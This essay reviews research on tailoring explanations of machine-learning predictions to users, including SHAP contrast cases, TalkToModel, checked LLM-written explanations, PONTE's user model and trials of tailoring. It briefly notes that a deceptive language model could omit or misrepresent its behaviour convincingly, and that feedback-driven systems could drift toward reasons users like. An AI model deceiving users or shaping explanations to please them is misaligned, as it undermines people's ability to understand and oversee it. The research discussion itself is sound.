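According to Schneider and Handali, a system can adapt an explanation's complexity, content, and presentation to a person. Ben needs only one new fact, so the interface can put the low debt first, show the income in grey as already known, and move the guarantor's score to a later page. The wording can vary too, since "debt-to-income ratio" may suit Ben but not the applicant.

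The scores depend on the contrast case. SHAP can use one refused applicant as its reference point instead of the population average. For example, Ben might have in mind a refused applicant whose income was just as high. Features that "stay open" then take that applicant's values, and the scores add up to 1, the difference between an approval and a refusal.

| Reader | Refused applicant used for comparison | Income | Debt | Guarantor |
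|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Low income, low debt, no guarantor | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | High income, high debt, no guarantor | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Carla | Low income, high debt, no guarantor | +1/2 | +1/2 | 0 |

Anna and Ben each get a single nonzero score, for the fact each lacks. The misleading −0.208 for the missing guarantor also disappears. It would disappear with any refused applicant as the comparison, because the bank never refuses anyone who has a guarantor.

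Carla's scores are less clear because they would also be +1/2 each if either a high income or low debt had been enough for a loan. The interface has to change one feature at a time to confirm that both were needed, then display that result in words.

The interface can also fit follow-up questions to the user. After telling Ben about the debt, it might offer to show what would have happened if the debt had been high. The simplest alternative is to let users adjust the display, for example by choosing how many features to see. This requires no guesses about the user's mind, but it works badly for people who don't know what information they lack.

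### Conversations that run the calculations

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that answers typed questions about a predictor. A language model translates each question into a small programming language with commands for selecting cases, changing features, ranking importance and finding counterfactuals. The system runs the commands and inserts the results into prewritten templates. A user can ask how important body mass index is for patients over 30, then ask which two features matter more "for these people", and the system will answer for the same group.

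When a question requires importance scores, TalkToModel computes them with SHAP and with four versions of LIME. It then makes small changes to the features that each method ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. It shows the scores from the method whose top features change the prediction most, unless the user has asked for a particular method.

Because the answers come from computed results, the language model cannot invent a score. It can still translate a question into the wrong commands, which gives the user a correct answer to a different question. On three sets of test questions, the best version produced exactly the intended commands 64 to 77 per cent of the time. For combinations of commands missing from its training data, it did so 24 to 51 per cent of the time. That version used T5 Large, which is far smaller than current language models. Current models would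 probably do much better.

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular point-and-click dashboard. Their participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training. Each participant answered five questions about a diabetes predictor with one tool and five similar questions with the other.

| Participants and tool | Questions answered | Correct, of those answered |
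|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers, dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% |
| Healthcare workers, TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% |
| Trained in machine learning, dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% |
| Trained in machine learning, TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% |

The median time per question fell from 159 to 76 seconds. These are large improvements, but questions such as "Is glucose more important than age for this patient?" tested whether people could find a result, so the study doesn't show whether they understood what the scores meant. Almost half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that required several steps of navigation.

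TalkToModel also does not model what the user believes. It tracks which patients the conversation is about, but not what the user has learned about them. If Anna and Ben typed the same question, they would get the same answer. They could follow up with better questions, but only if they knew what to ask.

### Text that restates scores and text that adds to them

More recent systems let a language model write the whole explanation. The text can suit any reader, but the reader can no longer assume that every statement comes from a calculation. *EvalxNLP* (2025) describes a cautious design where the language model puts importance scores into words without adding reasons for them.

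Text that only restates a table can still contain errors. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, look for three kinds of error in text based on SHAP scores: features in the wrong order, effects with the wrong sign, and incorrect feature values. One explanation about a student misstated how often the student went out, reversed the effect of weekend drinking, and swapped two features in the ranking.

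To catch such errors, one language model extracts the order, signs and values from the text, and a simple program compares them with the SHAP table. The writing model then uses the resulting list of mistakes to revise its text. He and Martens tested this with five language models on five datasets. With the best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the most basic design, three rounds of revision reduced the number of unfaithful texts by 90 per cent.

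A text can pass all these checks and still mislead. For example, "The high income and low debt counted in the applicant's favour, and the lack of a guarantor counted against them" matches the SHAP table for our loan, but it wrongly suggests that the applicant was lucky to be approved without a guarantor. The checks also do not cover reasons that the language model adds, such as a claim that the bank regards high earners as reliable.

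Some systems ask a language model to add its own reasons to an explanation. In its experiment, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave GPT-4o the three most important features according to SHAP and instructed it to supplement the reasons based on them but not replace them. Readers can't tell which reasons came from the predictor unless the display marks what the language model added.

*PONTE* (Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues, 2026) combines checks on its written explanations with a model of the user. The system explains predictions of diabetes and loan default. It compares every number in the text with the computed results and takes supporting claims from a curated collection of medical or financial documents. A document can confirm that high debt often leads to default, but not that this predictor relied on debt for that reason.

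The user model in PONTE consists of four numbers between 0 and 1, for how technical, long, analytically deep and action-oriented the text should be. They start from a typical profile, such as a patient or a clinician. After each explanation, a language model converts the user's comments into a change $\Delta_t$ between −1 and 1 for each number, and the system updates its settings $s_t$:

$$s_{t+1}=\text{clip}_{[0,1]}\bigl(s_t+0.2\,\Delta_t\bigr)$$

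The "clip" keeps each number between 0 and 1. If the technical setting is 0.9 and the user finds the text far too technical, a change of −1 lowers it to 0.7. Four such complaints would lower it from 0.9 to 0.1.

This model represents the user's preferences but not their knowledge. If Ben said he already knew about the income, none of the four numbers could record that. When PONTE explains a counterfactual, its completeness check requires the text to mention every feature that changes, even if the user already knows about it.

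Vineis and colleagues report that checking and revising made the texts much more complete and closer to the requested style than writing them in one pass. In the human evaluation, three people played assigned roles and gave feedback, and 17 others rated the texts. Readers largely recognised the intended style, but the study didn't test whether they understood the predictor better.

Updating a system until the user is happy also carries a risk. PONTE saves its settings once the user confirms that an explanation meets their expectations. That is reasonable for length and vocabulary, but if the same feedback could change which reasons appeared, the system would drift towards reasons that people like, which Sullivan calls explanation hacking. Users' trust would not protect against this. In some of the robot studies that Bauer and colleagues reviewed, people found robots that reason about human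 beliefs more helpful or more trustworthy, though nobody had checked whether the robots' explanations were faithful.

### When the language model explains itself

A language model can also make the prediction itself and explain it without computed scores. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) tested such explanations on financial data. Some models' explanations described a feature's effect as positive when the models' SHAP values showed a strongly negative one. The paper suggests that the models relied on what the features' names usually imply instead of on patterns in the data. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats such explanations as unverified and checks them against SHAP.

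An explanation that disagrees with SHAP is not necessarily wrong, because SHAP scores are poor predictors of the effect of changing a feature. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a different test and finds that seeing a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Both results can be true, because an explanation may improve predictions on average and still get the direction of one feature wrong.

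Neither result would justify letting a chatbot guess why a separate predictor approved a loan. Vineis and colleagues cite work by Mayne and others in which language models tried to find the smallest change that would alter a prediction. The models often made larger changes than necessary or failed to alter the prediction. The chatbot should instead query the loan predictor and report the result.

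Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, call for "agentic interpretability", in which a language model converses with the user, builds a picture of what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses it to help the user understand the model better. Without that picture, they argue, the model must either guess what the user needs or say far too much.

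The interface's model of the user can be implicit, as when an AI system takes into account a user's earlier statement that they know nothing about gravitational waves. It can also be an explicit record of what the user understands and finds confusing. An explicit record seems better for the bank, because Ben could read and correct it.

Kim and colleagues suggest testing a user's understanding of a model by prediction. The user might discuss with the model what it counts as a good response, then judge new responses and see how often the model agrees. During the conversation, the model could give short quizzes to find gaps in the user's understanding, much as the interface did when it asked Ben about an applicant with high debt.

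Kim and colleagues report no experiment testing the proposal, and they acknowledge its weaknesses. Language models often can't accurately explain their own behaviour. The user's replies are part of the method, so conversations will differ and methods will be hard to compare. A deceptive language model could also omit or misrepresent important behaviour, and an accurate model of the user would presumably help it do so convincingly. Kim and colleagues therefore think that methods which inspect a model's internals may be more suitable for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while altering its internals, to check whether its answers remain consistent with what researchers observe.

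### Trials of tailoring

The best evidence for tailoring comes from the tutoring program. In the earlier study by Conati and colleagues, 47 students received hints, and 30 of them could also view explanations. According to Bahel and colleagues' summary of the results, students low in conscientiousness learned more with explanations, while those high in conscientiousness learned less. Students with a low "need for cognition", meaning they don't much enjoy effortful thinking, paid less attention to the explanations.

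Bahel and colleagues then designed a version for students who were low in both traits. The first page of the explanation opened with the hint, and if students closed it within 27 seconds, a message encouraged them to keep reading. The researchers compared 20 students who used this version with 16 who used the original.

| Result | Original version | Tailored version |
|---|---|---|
| Students who read past the first page | 3 of 16 | 14 of 20 |
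| Average attention to explanations, per hint | 6.6 seconds | 34.1 seconds |
| Average learning gain, as a share of the maximum possible | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The gain in learning is very large for such a modest change, and the study needs repeating with more students. The study also cannot show that matching the explanation to the student caused the gain, because every participant had the two traits and the new version might have helped students without them too. The content of the explanations stayed the same. The researchers identified suitable students by questionnaire before the experiment, so the program did not have to infer anything about them.

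The encouraging message shows that an interface can easily misjudge people. Of the ten students who received the message, seven dismissed it. Four of those seven had already spent more than 27 seconds on an earlier explanation. Parts of the text were the same each time, so these students had probably read them before, but the program treated their speed as a lack of effort. Bahel and colleagues recommend taking earlier reading into account, which would amount to a simple model of what the student knows.

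In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) doubt that personal traits are a good basis for tailoring explanations. They asked 149 people to review comments that a classifier had labelled toxic or non-toxic, with the ten words LIME ranked as most important highlighted. They recorded participants' age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits, and tested their understanding with questions worth 15 points.

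Only age and openness to new experiences predicted the test scores. Together with the other personality traits, they explained about 11 per cent of the variation. A 20-year age difference corresponded to roughly one point on the test. None of the characteristics predicted how much people engaged with the task. People's ratings of their own understanding had almost no correlation with their test scores (0.01), so the ratings would be a poor basis for adapting an interface.

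Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and ask whether anyone would fill in a long questionnaire for a system they use once. But everyone in their study saw the same kind of explanation, so it tested whether users' traits predict understanding, not whether tailoring explanations improves it. Few participants had much experience with AI, and the study didn't measure what they already knew about particular cases, which is how Anna and Ben differ.

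*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four techniques that raise language models' scores on theory-of-mind benchmarks also improve simulated conversations with users. The benchmarks mostly consist of questions about characters in stories. The study applied the techniques to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, both far behind current models. None produced a significant improvement in conversations about mathematics, coding or editing. Some slightly raised automated ratings of emotional support conversations. GPT-4o's largest gain on one benchmark was from 7.37 to 7.58.

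The researchers also had 100 people hold three-round conversations about problems such as a job crisis and rank anonymous replies from different versions of a model. Participants showed no significant preference in either model family (p = 0.52 and p = 0.94). These were support conversations, so they provide little direct evidence about explaining a predictor. But Gong and colleagues suggest that practical tasks depend more on tracking what users know, and an explanation for Ben depends on that too. A model that scores well on stories about other people's beliefs may still not notice which fact Ben lacks.

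Conversation may help even without a user model. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 studies with human participants. It found that explanations generally made people feel they understood more but had mixed effects on tested understanding, and that interactive systems tended to do better. A trial that compares a tailored chatbot with a static chart therefore cannot show that tailoring made the difference. A better control group would use the same chatbot with another person's profile. If participants did just as well with the wrong profile, the user model would be adding nothing.

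### Different reasons for the same decision

If the interface works as intended, Ben hears that the bank approved the loan because the debt was low, and Anna hears that it was because the income was high. When they compare these explanations, they may suspect that one of them was misled. Kim and colleagues discuss a similar objection to explanation by conversation. Everyone sees the same chart, so people can share it, criticise it and reach agreement, but a private conversation leaves them with no shared explanation to examine. Kim and colleagues suggest ending the conversation with a written summary that people can check and improve.

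The bank could attach the same record to every explanation. The record would contain the rule, the applicant's features, the scores and the full explanation for someone who knew neither fact. Ben and Anna could then see that each had received half of the full explanation. An applicant who wanted to challenge a refusal could also refer to this fixed record, whatever the chatbot had emphasised.

Fairness is harder when a decision has several sufficient reasons. Suppose a successful loan applicant had a guarantor as well as a high income and low debt. The bank could tell one person that the guarantor was enough and another that the income and debt were enough. Both statements would be true, but someone who heard only about the guarantor might think the loan depended on having one. Schneider and Handali propose that fairness could mean giving everyone explanations of equal quality, including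 how accurately they match the model and how much effort they require. By that standard, the two people could receive different explanations, but both should be able to find out that the other reason was also enough for approval.
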